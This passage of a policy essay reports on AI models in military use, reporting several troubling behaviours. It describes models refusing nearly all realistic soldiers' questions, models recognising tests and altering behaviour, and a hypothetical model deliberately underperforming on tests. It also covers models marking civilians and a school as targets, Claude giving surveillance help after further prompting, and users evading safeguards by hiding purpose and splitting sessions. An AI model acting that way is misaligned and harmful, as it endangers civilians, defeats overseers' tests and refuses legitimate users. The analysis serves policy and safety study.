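For now, the Pentagon, which treats Anthropic's products as a security risk, can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 1 December, Anthropic opened its Mythos 5.2 model to approved cybersecurity teams in the US public sector through a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers there can also use it for work covered by US arms export rules.

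### What other developers accepted

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). These companies had already worked with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes an intimate relationship between the military and all four developers, including Anthropic.

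OpenAI's stated limits look similar to Anthropic's. In principles published on 8 July, the company said that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's view that companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone".

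If the Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI, it is unclear why it refused similar ones from Anthropic. The contracts may differ in their wording, or in who decides whether an operation breaks the rules. A ban on directing autonomous weapons is much weaker if the Pentagon alone decides what counts as autonomous. Lin's finding of retaliation suggests a second explanation, compatible with the first, that officials objected to Anthropic's public criticism as much as to its terms.

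The terms Google and xAI agreed to are less clear. Because the Pentagon demanded permission for any lawful use, they are unlikely to have obtained a veto over individual operations, but OpenAI's example shows that the demand did not rule out all written limits.

OpenAI argues that its limits are enforceable because it combines the contract with technical controls and supplies its models only through the cloud. A weapon that has to work without a connection can't depend on a model in a distant data centre. Cloud deployment can also let OpenAI keep its classifiers running and fix problems it finds in the model. This gives it more control than it would have over a copy on a military computer.

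The argument is weaker for surveillance, because analysing huge collections of records is the kind of work people do in the cloud. It also doesn't cover every weapon. A cloud model could mark targets in an image and send their positions to other software that controls a drone. OpenAI would have to detect this from the requests, which might look like ordinary image analysis and which its staff would need permission to see. No outsider has publicly tested these controls in a classified system.

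The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another difficulty, because the majority accepted that a developer's ability to restrict its model could be a supply-chain risk, whatever the developer's motive. The more effectively OpenAI can enforce its limits against the Pentagon's wishes, the more its position resembles the one the court allowed the Pentagon to punish. OpenAI may be safe as long as it and the Pentagon agree on how to read the contract, but its controls matter most when the two disagree.

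### How often models refuse military requests

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often 31 public models refuse to answer soldiers' questions. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones seem unsuitable. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers would realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. Another model sorted the answers into refusals, evasions and real answers.

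| Model | Answered | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.9% | 96.7% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave an evasive or blank answer or lacked the information. The rates do not describe ordinary military use, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. On this test, OpenAI's models refused nearly everything, while Claude, whose developer the Pentagon blacklisted, answered almost as many questions as Grok 4.

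Refusals of this kind would not hold back a military that has a model's weights. FitzGerald and colleagues altered a 20-billion-parameter military model built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The share of questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, and its performance on other military tasks fell by only about 2% on average. It still refused 29% of the questions, so they recommend changing how military models are trained, starting at an earlier stage. The result shows that a small company can do this work for a government, although a 20-billion-parameter model is no substitute for a leading hosted one.

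Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested a use closer to the one Anthropic had refused. Vals AI evaluates models, and its customers include parts of the US government. It showed models computer-generated drone images of a fictional battlefield in Ukraine and asked them to mark military targets. It also used real satellite photographs of Minab, where a wall had separated the school from the military compound for years. In a longer test, a model reported whether people were visible in drone images. Simulated strikes followed its positive reports, and the model then saw the results.

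NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that the models tested usually marked targets in drone images when asked. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 36%, but a simple change to the request raised this to 82%. No classifier blocked a response, although the same companies use classifiers against requests about biological weapons and hacking.

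Many of the targets that models marked were people or places an army must not attack, such as civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 69% of its responses, at least twice the rate of any model from another company, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. In the longer test, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, simulated strikes hit six people whom Opus 5.5 had helped to find before the model declined to continue. None of the six was a lawful target, and two were small children.

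Vals AI measured whether the public versions of these models would take part, not their overall accuracy or how they would perform in a real military system. A developer may also supply armed forces with a different version. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that trained refusals keep current models out of targeting.

How often a developer's models mark targets can also change quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months before the war, marked a target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 does so in 92%. Over the same period, Grok's rate fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers connect Claude's change to a new version of the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, which dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. That may be the cause, but the newer models also differ in many other ways. If the press reports about Iran are right, some version of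 Claude gave targeting advice while the public version mostly did not mark targets in satellite images. The military may have had a more permissive version or asked for a different kind of help.

A model can learn to refuse questions about killing from their wording, but a request to draw a box around a vehicle could also come from a mapping company or a rescue team. This may explain why GPT-5.2 refused almost all the veterans' questions while the models in the Vals test mostly marked targets when asked, though the two studies used different models. Researchers who want refusals to cover targeting will probably have to train models to recognise what a task is for.

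Anthropic called the Vals results unacceptable and said the examples clearly broke its rules. On 8 October, before Vals published the results, the company had announced a ban on using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software or to weaponise drones. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were developing more safeguards. These may reduce misuse by ordinary customers, but a government with its own agreement could negotiate an exception.

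### Who should decide

Many people think a developer should not be able to restrict lawful military use. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which supports the Trump administration's position, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or change critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. On this view, a model that refuses a lawful order is unreliable, and counting the refusal as a safety gain assumes that the company's judgement is better than the government's.

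This argument is strongest when a refusal comes without warning. A soldier who asks how a terrorist group builds its bombs may be trying to avoid one, and voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and can't remove them. But a company that states its terms before it signs a contract leaves the government free to use another supplier, as the Pentagon did. Declining to sell something is much less of an intrusion than interfering with an operation. Lin similarly wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier but not to punish one for its views.

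Anthropic's case on weapons is mainly that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings. The Vals results support this, and a developer probably knows its model's weaknesses better than an official who has just bought it. A supporter of the Pentagon could reply that soldiers also mistake civilians for combatants, so the fair comparison is between the mistakes people make with the model and without it. Nobody has published that comparison for language models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that the safety tests developers run before release leave out international law and military decisions, so the companies have little relevant evidence.

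The reliability argument will weaken if models improve, but the surveillance argument won't, because a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier. Some uses may be lawful only because legislators never expected them. When government agents had to read files one by one, most people were protected because the agents didn't have time to look at them. A model that can read everything removes this protection without any change in the law. Anthropic can reasonably decline to help with such surveillance, but its moral judgment has no special authority, and another company may reasonably disagree.

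Someone can favour a strong military and still think that its suppliers should be able to say no. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full appeals court to rehear Anthropic's case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching.

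### Contracts without law behind them

The fourth premise is half right. The US government showed that it can do great damage to a developer that refuses its terms, but it has not publicly forced one to remove a safeguard. It did not need to, because other developers were willing to supply it. In the earlier formula for switching, *s* was close to 1, and the replacement models were nearly as good. Anthropic's refusal may have changed which model the Pentagon uses but had little effect on what the Pentagon can do.

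Anthropic failed to make its limits a condition for supplying the military, which looks more like a failure of contracts than of technical safeguards. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a government can avoid one company's limits by signing with another. Claude's refusals had enough effect at one agency that the government used them as evidence in court. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but this is weak reassurance because such use could be secret.

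Developers could try to close this gap by all insisting on the same limits. The government would then have to use the Defense Production Act, alter an open-weight model or train its own. Each option would take time and might give it a worse model, so joint limits could have some effect. But each company would be tempted to drop the limits to win a large contract, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, lets the Pentagon exclude companies that keep them.

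A law against particular uses would apply whichever model the military chose. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, though it has a commercial reason to prefer rules that also bind its competitors. Elected representatives would set the limits, which would address much of the objection that companies lack democratic authority. A government could still ignore the law, and the D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere during a war suggests that courts might be slow to enforce it. But officials who break a law risk more than officials who change suppliers, and a developer that refused to help break the law would have a much stronger case in court than Anthropic has had.

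## What armed groups and foreign militaries gain from available models

A US law on military AI would not bind the Chinese army or an armed group in Yemen. The critics' fourth premise may understate the problem, because foreign users often don't need to compel a developer or build their own model. They can use a hosted model while hiding their identity and purpose, or download an open-weight model. Safeguards can obstruct covert use of a hosted model, but how much this helps depends on how much worse the open-weight model is at the same job.

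### Weapons work on Claude

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons. The company detected all six itself and banned the accounts.

| Country | Likely user | What they used Claude for | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Weapons cell | Guidance software for missiles | One test launch, apparently a failure |
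| China | Defence manufacturer | Anti-torpedo system | Proposal of over 200 pages and some software |
| Russia | Freelance programmers | Swarm of attack drones | Software tested in simulation, partly loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Military-industrial researcher | Planning attacks on air defences | 12 versions of the software |
| Russia | Procurement manager | Buying goods despite European trade controls | Quote requests and tender documents |
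| China | Defence intelligence writer | Research on foreign microwave weapons | Briefings for senior officials |

The cell in northern Yemen came closest to a working weapon. It was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and another missile with several variants. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers, with separate copies of the model writing code, doing research and reviewing the results. Safeguards blocked many of their requests, but they got others through by hiding their purpose and dividing the work between sessions. Within hours of a failed launch, they asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but by the time it banned them, they had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

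The Russian freelancers designed their drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so most of the activity Anthropic could see looked harmless.

The Chinese researcher who worked on air defences changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic links the researcher to institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researcher also ran a private model on an internal network and had connected the software to that model. The ban therefore ended the researcher's access to Claude but not to the software or the other model.

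Most of these users were suppliers, researchers or freelancers rather than military units. This may reflect who uses Claude more than who does weapons work with AI, because militaries have good reason to keep their secrets off a foreign company's servers. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a paper in which researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit called outside models unsuitable for classified information. The most sensitive work probably never reaches a hosted American model, so safeguards on those models cannot stop it.

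After these cases, Anthropic introduced classifiers to block work on weapons and powerful explosives. It expects them to be imperfect, since much of the engineering also has civilian uses. The Russian procurement case would be especially hard for a classifier to catch, because each request for a price or a tender document looked like routine office work.

### Chinese state surveillance

Claude's safeguards also had mixed results against surveillance. One user, whom Anthropic tentatively considers a contractor for Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or create fake identities on a large scale, but the user could continue without that help.

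Another operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The files included weaknesses that officials could exploit. One operator did work that would once have taken a team of analysts. A contractor probably ran a third operation, which used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings on threats to political stability.

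The most direct use by states came from accounts that Anthropic connects to local police and state security offices. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A state security office used Claude for daily briefings on activists abroad and wrote a manual to help colleagues do the same. In one of these cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

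Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own Kimi model. One of these customers, probably connected with the PLA, uploaded surveillance-camera records of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer did not know they were using Claude and was apparently content to use a Chinese model. If Anthropic is right, a ban on Chinese customers failed because a Chinese company was reselling the service under another name.

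Some governments can continue AI surveillance without a hosted model. A consultant for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and compiles files on their users without a court order. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further design work with Claude but did not affect the system. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company has seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards blocked them. This is some of the clearest evidence that blocked users switch, though Klein did not say how many do.

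Klein also told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Lower costs can still put more people at risk, because a security office that could previously afford to investigate only prominent activists may start investigating their relatives and friends too.

### Where the gap between models matters

Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) on the same day as its misuse report. The paper compares how well several Claude models and open-weight ones, mainly Kimi K3, can do parts of this work. In the drone tests, each model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and could revise it after every launch. Each model made five attempts at each of nine settings, with 12 launches per attempt.

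| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% (Opus 5) | 15% |
| Hits on a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% (Opus 5) | 1.6% |
| Hits over all nine settings | 20% (Opus 5) | 1.6% |
| Photographs, median error | 37 km (Mythos Preview) | 385 km |
| Photographs located to within 1 km | 23.7% (Mythos Preview) | 16.7% |
| People located from their posts, median error | 20 km (Mythos Preview) | 26 km |

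Kimi K3 hit the vehicle about nine times in 540 launches, almost always when it was parked and easy to see. The 12 launches in each attempt shared code that the model was gradually revising, so each percentage is based on only five separate attempts. With so few attempts, small differences between models are unreliable, but chance hardly explains a gap as large as 80% versus 15%. No model dealt consistently with camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that tried to escape.

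Kimi K3 did much better on an easier task, dropping a simulated payload within five metres of a stationary target. It succeeded in 83% of flights, while Opus 5 almost never missed. When the target moved slowly, Kimi K3 succeeded in 53% of flights and Opus 5 in 76%. When the target weaved and the wind gusted, Kimi K3 almost never succeeded and Opus 5 succeeded in 28% of flights. A user blocked from Opus 5 who switches to Kimi K3 therefore keeps most of the success rate on the simplest version of the task, but almost none of it on the hardest.

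Kimi K3's median error in locating photographs was 385 kilometres, ten times that of Mythos Preview, but the public can't use Mythos Preview. A covert customer would be more likely to use Opus 5, which had a median error of 181 kilometres. Someone trying to find a person gains little from knowing that they are within 181 kilometres instead of 385, so the share of photographs placed within one kilometre seems a more useful measure. By that measure, the open-weight Kimi K3 almost matches the hosted Opus 5, with 16.7% against 18.0%.

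Anthropic tested how well models could locate people from their writing, using a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users in a public research collection from 2010. GLM-5.2 had a median error of 31 kilometres, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5. Guessing New York every time gave an error of 727 kilometres. At least one of the six models reliably placed 8% of the users within a kilometre of home, mostly because those users had mentioned a street, a campus building or another named place. A patient human reader could have noticed the same clues, but a model can read thousands of accounts.

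These tests do not show what anyone could do in a war. The drones were simulated, the landscape and camera were much simpler than in reality, and none of the software ran on real hardware. Anthropic did not measure uplift. It regards the results as a minimum because the models worked without the internet or an engineer to correct them. An engineer might help Kimi K3 more than Opus 5, since Anthropic thinks human help could fix many of the weaker models' mistakes. If so, a state with good engineers would lose less by switching from Opus 5 to Kimi K3 than a small group without them.

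In the same article, Anthropic argues for protecting democratic countries' lead in advanced chips, so it has a political as well as a commercial interest in the results. But some of the results are uncomfortable for the company. Opus 5, which customers can use, produced the best drone software, ahead of the restricted Mythos models. Restricting only the models with the strongest hacking skills would therefore leave the most useful model for drone software available.

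### The Chinese military and open-weight models

China's military can use strong models from Chinese companies, several of which publish their weights. Its researchers were adapting American models even before DeepSeek became well known. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the military's main research academy, had turned an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for answering military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban on downloaded copies.

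The PLA's requests for AI are easier to document than its use of AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. Many requests set short deadlines, which the researchers interpret as rapid and fairly cheap experimentation, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A military that experiments this way will probably abandon many of its projects, so the large number of requests does not mean that the PLA has many working systems.

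DeepSeek appears often in the more recent documents. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for tools built on its models from about six months of 2025. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders that year, according to Taiwan News (2025). Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that appear on the PLA's procurement platform every day, though the military presumably doesn't list its most sensitive purchases on a public website.

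A count of notices can also include the same project twice. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 request for a cyber range, a network where personnel practise attack and defence, that called for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that a notice for a cyber range dated 10 July used the same two phrases. The second notice might be for another range or a later stage of the same one.

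The July notice comes from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The committees also found a 2024 request to run GLM models from Zhipu (the Chinese name of Z.ai) on a military office network. They report with "moderate confidence" that visits by people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit indicate a channel between the unit and the company. But IANS notes that the committees did not say what the visitors discussed and identified no live operation that used DeepSeek.

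The committees recommend building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. If such a model were also open-weight, the PLA could download it. American companies might then depend less on Chinese developers, but the recommendation would not restrict military use abroad.

The most solid reports of actual use concern support work. The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military* says military hospitals use DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to doctors. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a senior engineer at the institute that designs some of China's fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for research. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* says China's military probably also uses DeepSeek for intelligence work, but that judgement depends on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool. Recorded Future sells intelligence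 about security threats, and the contractor had a product to promote.

Patents and papers describe more dramatic uses, such as packs of robot dogs and drone swarms that track targets by themselves. Reuters could not establish that all these products existed, and The Jerusalem Post repeats Reuters' caution that a patent does not necessarily describe working technology. The Jamestown Foundation cites experts at an artillery academy run by China's military who found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They also found that the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive tactical advice.

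Hosted American models have contributed to this work through distillation. Military Times reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe training local models on the outputs of American ones. The PLA unit that considered outside models unsuitable for secrets used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for monitoring social media.

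Developers could try to block this kind of copying, but losing access to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku would hinder these researchers little today, because Chinese companies now publish far stronger open-weight models. Blocking access to the newest hosted models might matter more, though a smaller model trained on their answers would gain only some of their abilities.

### Materials, testing and trained people

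A model that writes good software speeds up only part of a weapons programme. Suppose a programme takes *T* months, software accounts for a share *f* of that time, and a model makes the software work *k* times as fast. If the stages follow one another, the programme now takes

*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

A hypothetical programme takes 36 months, nine of them for software. A model that tripled the speed of software work would shorten the programme to 30 months, and one that wrote the software instantly would shorten it only to 27. Further improvements in models therefore save less and less time unless they also help with the other stages.

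The formula applies only to groups that could have finished without the model. A cell with a workshop but no guidance engineer might never finish. For that cell, a model that can do the engineer's job could make the weapon possible, which is much more serious than saving six months.

Real testing is also slower and more expensive than simulation. A model in Anthropic's tests could lose a dozen simulated drones at no cost, while every failed rocket uses up parts that a small group may struggle to replace. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now, and says researchers still need to find out whether AI helps overcome it. In the Russian procurement case, Claude found middlemen and worked out how to disguise where goods were going, which suggests AI can help a little, though someone still had to sell and ship the goods.

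These limits are much weaker for small drones than for long-range missiles, because fighters can buy drones in ordinary shops and adapt them. The limits hardly apply to surveillance, because a state that already has phone records, camera footage and police files mainly needs people to go through them all, and models are good at replacing that labour.

### Which users hosted safeguards hinder

Safeguards on hosted models seem most useful against armed groups that have some weapons hardware but few software engineers. If such a group has to use Kimi K3 instead of Opus 5, it may lose most of the help it wanted with difficult guidance work, assuming the simulations are reasonably accurate. The case of the Yemeni cell shows that safeguards have to take effect before a group builds tools that run without the hosted model.

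They should also hinder the freelancers and small contractors who work for larger militaries, but less, because these users often have the skills to adapt another model. The Chinese air-defence researcher already had one running. Blocking such users may delay or weaken a project, but a government that cares about it can assign more staff.

The effect on a major military's own programmes is probably slight. China, for example, has capable models that it can run on private networks, and engineers who can adapt them. The effect on state surveillance is also likely to be small, because open-weight models already read, sort and summarise text well enough. In the earlier switching formula, the unguarded model's success rate *u* is close to the guarded model's *g* for this work, so a refusal prevents little even when the user can't get around it.

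Monitoring accounts can still help when refusing requests does not. Governments and United Nations investigators have usually learned about secret weapons programmes from captured hardware and public records, often after someone has used the weapon. A model developer can sometimes detect the work months earlier, while the weapon is still being designed, and warn the authorities. Developers will see less of this work if open-weight models get better at weapon guidance and more armed groups run their own.

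## Which safety research keeps its value after capabilities spread

By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni weapons cell, its members had simulation tools that ran without Claude, so no safeguard on Claude could affect those tools. The critics' fifth premise is that all safety research has this weakness, because it only protects models and stops mattering once attackers have an unguarded model or tools of their own. Developers' published research lists include other kinds of work, but they don't show how much of it would still help if every attacker had a strong model without safeguards.

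### Nine kinds of research

After a capability has spread, research can still limit what a model does for an attacker who controls it, or protect people whichever model the attacker uses. Even if nobody could remove a model's refusals, an attacker could switch to another model. Repairing a flaw in a web server prevents attackers from exploiting that flaw, no matter which model they use.

| Kind of research | Does it work on a model the attacker controls? | Does it help if the attacker has an equally capable, unguarded model? |
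|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Only until someone removes it | No |
| Classifiers | No | No |
| Data filtering | Partly, for specialist knowledge | No |
| Tamper resistance | Slightly | No |
| Capability testing | It measures the model but doesn't limit it | Yes, if defenders act on the results |
| Automated vulnerability repair | It doesn't need to | Yes, once users install the fixes |
| Detection of attacks | It doesn't need to | Yes, though attackers can adapt |
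| Reliability testing for military systems | Only if the military chooses to test | It may reduce mistakes, but not deliberate harm |
| Alignment to a user's instructions | Yes, to the attacker's benefit | No |

The critics' argument is strongest against refusal training, classifiers and tamper resistance. These safeguards still prevent some misuse as long as unguarded models are weaker or some blocked users give up, but they prevent less as open-weight models catch up.

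Data filtering could be more effective than the table suggests if enough developers used it. If every strong open-weight model lacked the same knowledge about biological weapons, an attacker couldn't get that knowledge by switching from one to another.

Vulnerability repair is the clearest exception to the fifth premise, and the spread of capabilities can help it. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios. Some were in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. These are the company's own figures, and, as with Glasswing, the flaws found still have to be fixed. Research on writing, testing and safely installing patches now seems more useful than research on finding more flaws.

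Detecting attacks also works whichever model the attacker used. Even if a bank doesn't know which model a thief used, it can notice that an employee's account is copying thousands of files at night. But attackers can test their methods against any security product they can buy, as the suspected Russian espionage group did with its malware. They would find it harder to test against a system that has learned what is normal on one company's network, because they can't get a copy.

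Reliability testing for military systems mostly addresses mistakes, not misuse. It could prevent a model from labeling a school as a barracks, but it would not stop a government that meant to hit the school.

### How testing changes a release

Capability testing helps only if developers or defenders act on the results. A developer gives a model tasks such as building an exploit, compares its performance with a limit set in advance, and then decides whether to publish the model, restrict it or hold it back. Defenders can use the results to learn what to prepare for.

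Suppose tests detect a dangerous model with probability *d*, and the developer then delays its release by *m* months with probability *a*. Testing delays the release of a dangerous model by *d* × *a* × *m* months on average. With invented values of 80%, 50% and four months, the average delay is 1.6 months. If a rival is going to publish an equally dangerous model in two weeks, the useful delay is at most half a month, and the average falls to about six days. Better tests raise *d*, but the other two numbers depend on the developer and its rivals. If the developer would publish whatever the tests found, *a* is zero, and testing helps only if someone else acts on the results.

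Tests may also be getting less reliable. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that some leading models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. That finding concerns how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do, but a model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test would also make *d* smaller.

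Developers also differ in what they do with similar results. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can do minimal evaluation and then freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. It proposes a tiered approach, in which developers widen access only as evidence accumulates that the risks are manageable. Z.ai tried a brief version of this in August 2026.

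### Z.ai's staged release

Safety practices, like capabilities, can spread between companies. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, and said it would gradually admit more. Baptista and Chen noted that this resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers are getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models. Wagner has a stake in that judgment, because Concordia has worked with Z.ai on a risk-management framework, but the delay seems to have set a precedent.

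The precautions came rather late. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai had rewarded the model during training for finding security flaws but had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them. The company could have dropped some of that training when it saw the results, though the model might then have been less useful to defenders.

The same article contrasts Z.ai's temporary precautions with the lasting controls at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Critics cited by Baptista and Chen objected that safeguards are harder to enforce once a model has been downloaded, and Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

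The licence does little to restore that control. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian company noze, describes it as almost identical to the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell software. The main difference is a security review by Z.ai, which some businesses must pass before using the model commercially. It applies to those that sell access to the model and whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

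The licence's review clause could make a large cloud company screen its customers more carefully. It might also give Z.ai some influence over its biggest potential competitors, which would be a commercial reason for including it. But the clause exempts every smaller hosting company, and a criminal who downloads the weights has no reason to obey a licence. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which built a Chrome exploit for about $20 in Anthropic's test, has the plain MIT licence, which requires no review. By 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, almost five times as many as the larger model.

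GLM-5.3's staged release was probably too short, and the model's refusals too weak, to prevent much misuse. The value of the staged release depends on what developers do next. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all gave defenders their next models four months before publishing them, this would probably do more against hacking than any refusals they could train. Each company would risk losing customers to a rival that published sooner, so a single precedent may not be enough to persuade them.

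### Alignment as a tool for censors

Some safety research may increase misuse. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship and manipulation. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. The methods themselves don't determine whose values the model will follow.

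Because people disagree about where free speech ends, Ball and Hackemann limit their claim to two kinds of misuse. The first is controlling information in ways that violate internationally recognised human rights. The second is controlling it in ways that serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the control.

China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A developer elsewhere might write a similar set of questions about explosives and train a model to refuse them in the same way.

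Private companies can do this too. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and its answers soon changed. On the website for their paper *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit* (2026), Ball and Hackemann attribute the changes to edits to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's message. Such edits take little effort and no retraining.

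Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Some Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that script. A developer who trains a model on this text can reproduce its omissions without knowing it.

Research on making safeguards durable creates the most direct conflict, because a method that made refusals permanent would help a censor as much as a biosecurity official. The ability to train away refusals is dangerous when they concern nerve gas, but useful to a reader who wants a Chinese open-weight model to discuss Tiananmen Square. Filtering the training data, the most durable safeguard so far, would also be the most durable form of censorship, since a model can't describe an event missing from its training data unless someone supplies the information.

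Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they consider it necessary for preventing serious harm. Stopping it might not hinder censors much. Chinese companies begin by filtering text with lists of forbidden keywords, and Musk's company could change Grok by editing a paragraph. Neither technique depends on the latest alignment research. Companies would also continue much of the work because customers want assistants that follow instructions. This defence of alignment research is weaker for research meant mainly to make control more precise or harder to remove, since that could give censors something they don't already have.

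Ball and Hackemann's remedies include competition between many models, so that no government or company controls what everyone can learn. This would protect readers from censorship, but attackers refused by one model could try another. Competition could limit censorship without helping attackers if the models gave different political answers but refused the same requests for help with weapons. Developers would then need to agree on which refusals are about safety, and governments would try to influence that decision. China's rules, for example, prohibit content that threatens national unity or social stability.

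They also call for independent tests that show which information a model suppresses and which values its developer trained into it. This work would keep its value as capabilities spread, because outsiders can test a downloaded model at least as easily as a hosted one. But someone allowed to use only approved models would still have few alternatives after reading the results.

An army benefits from obedient models much as a censor does, and it may be able to retrain or replace a model that refuses unlawful orders. So alignment research that helps whoever controls the model probably spreads more easily than research that limits what they can do with it.

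### Safety language and military adoption

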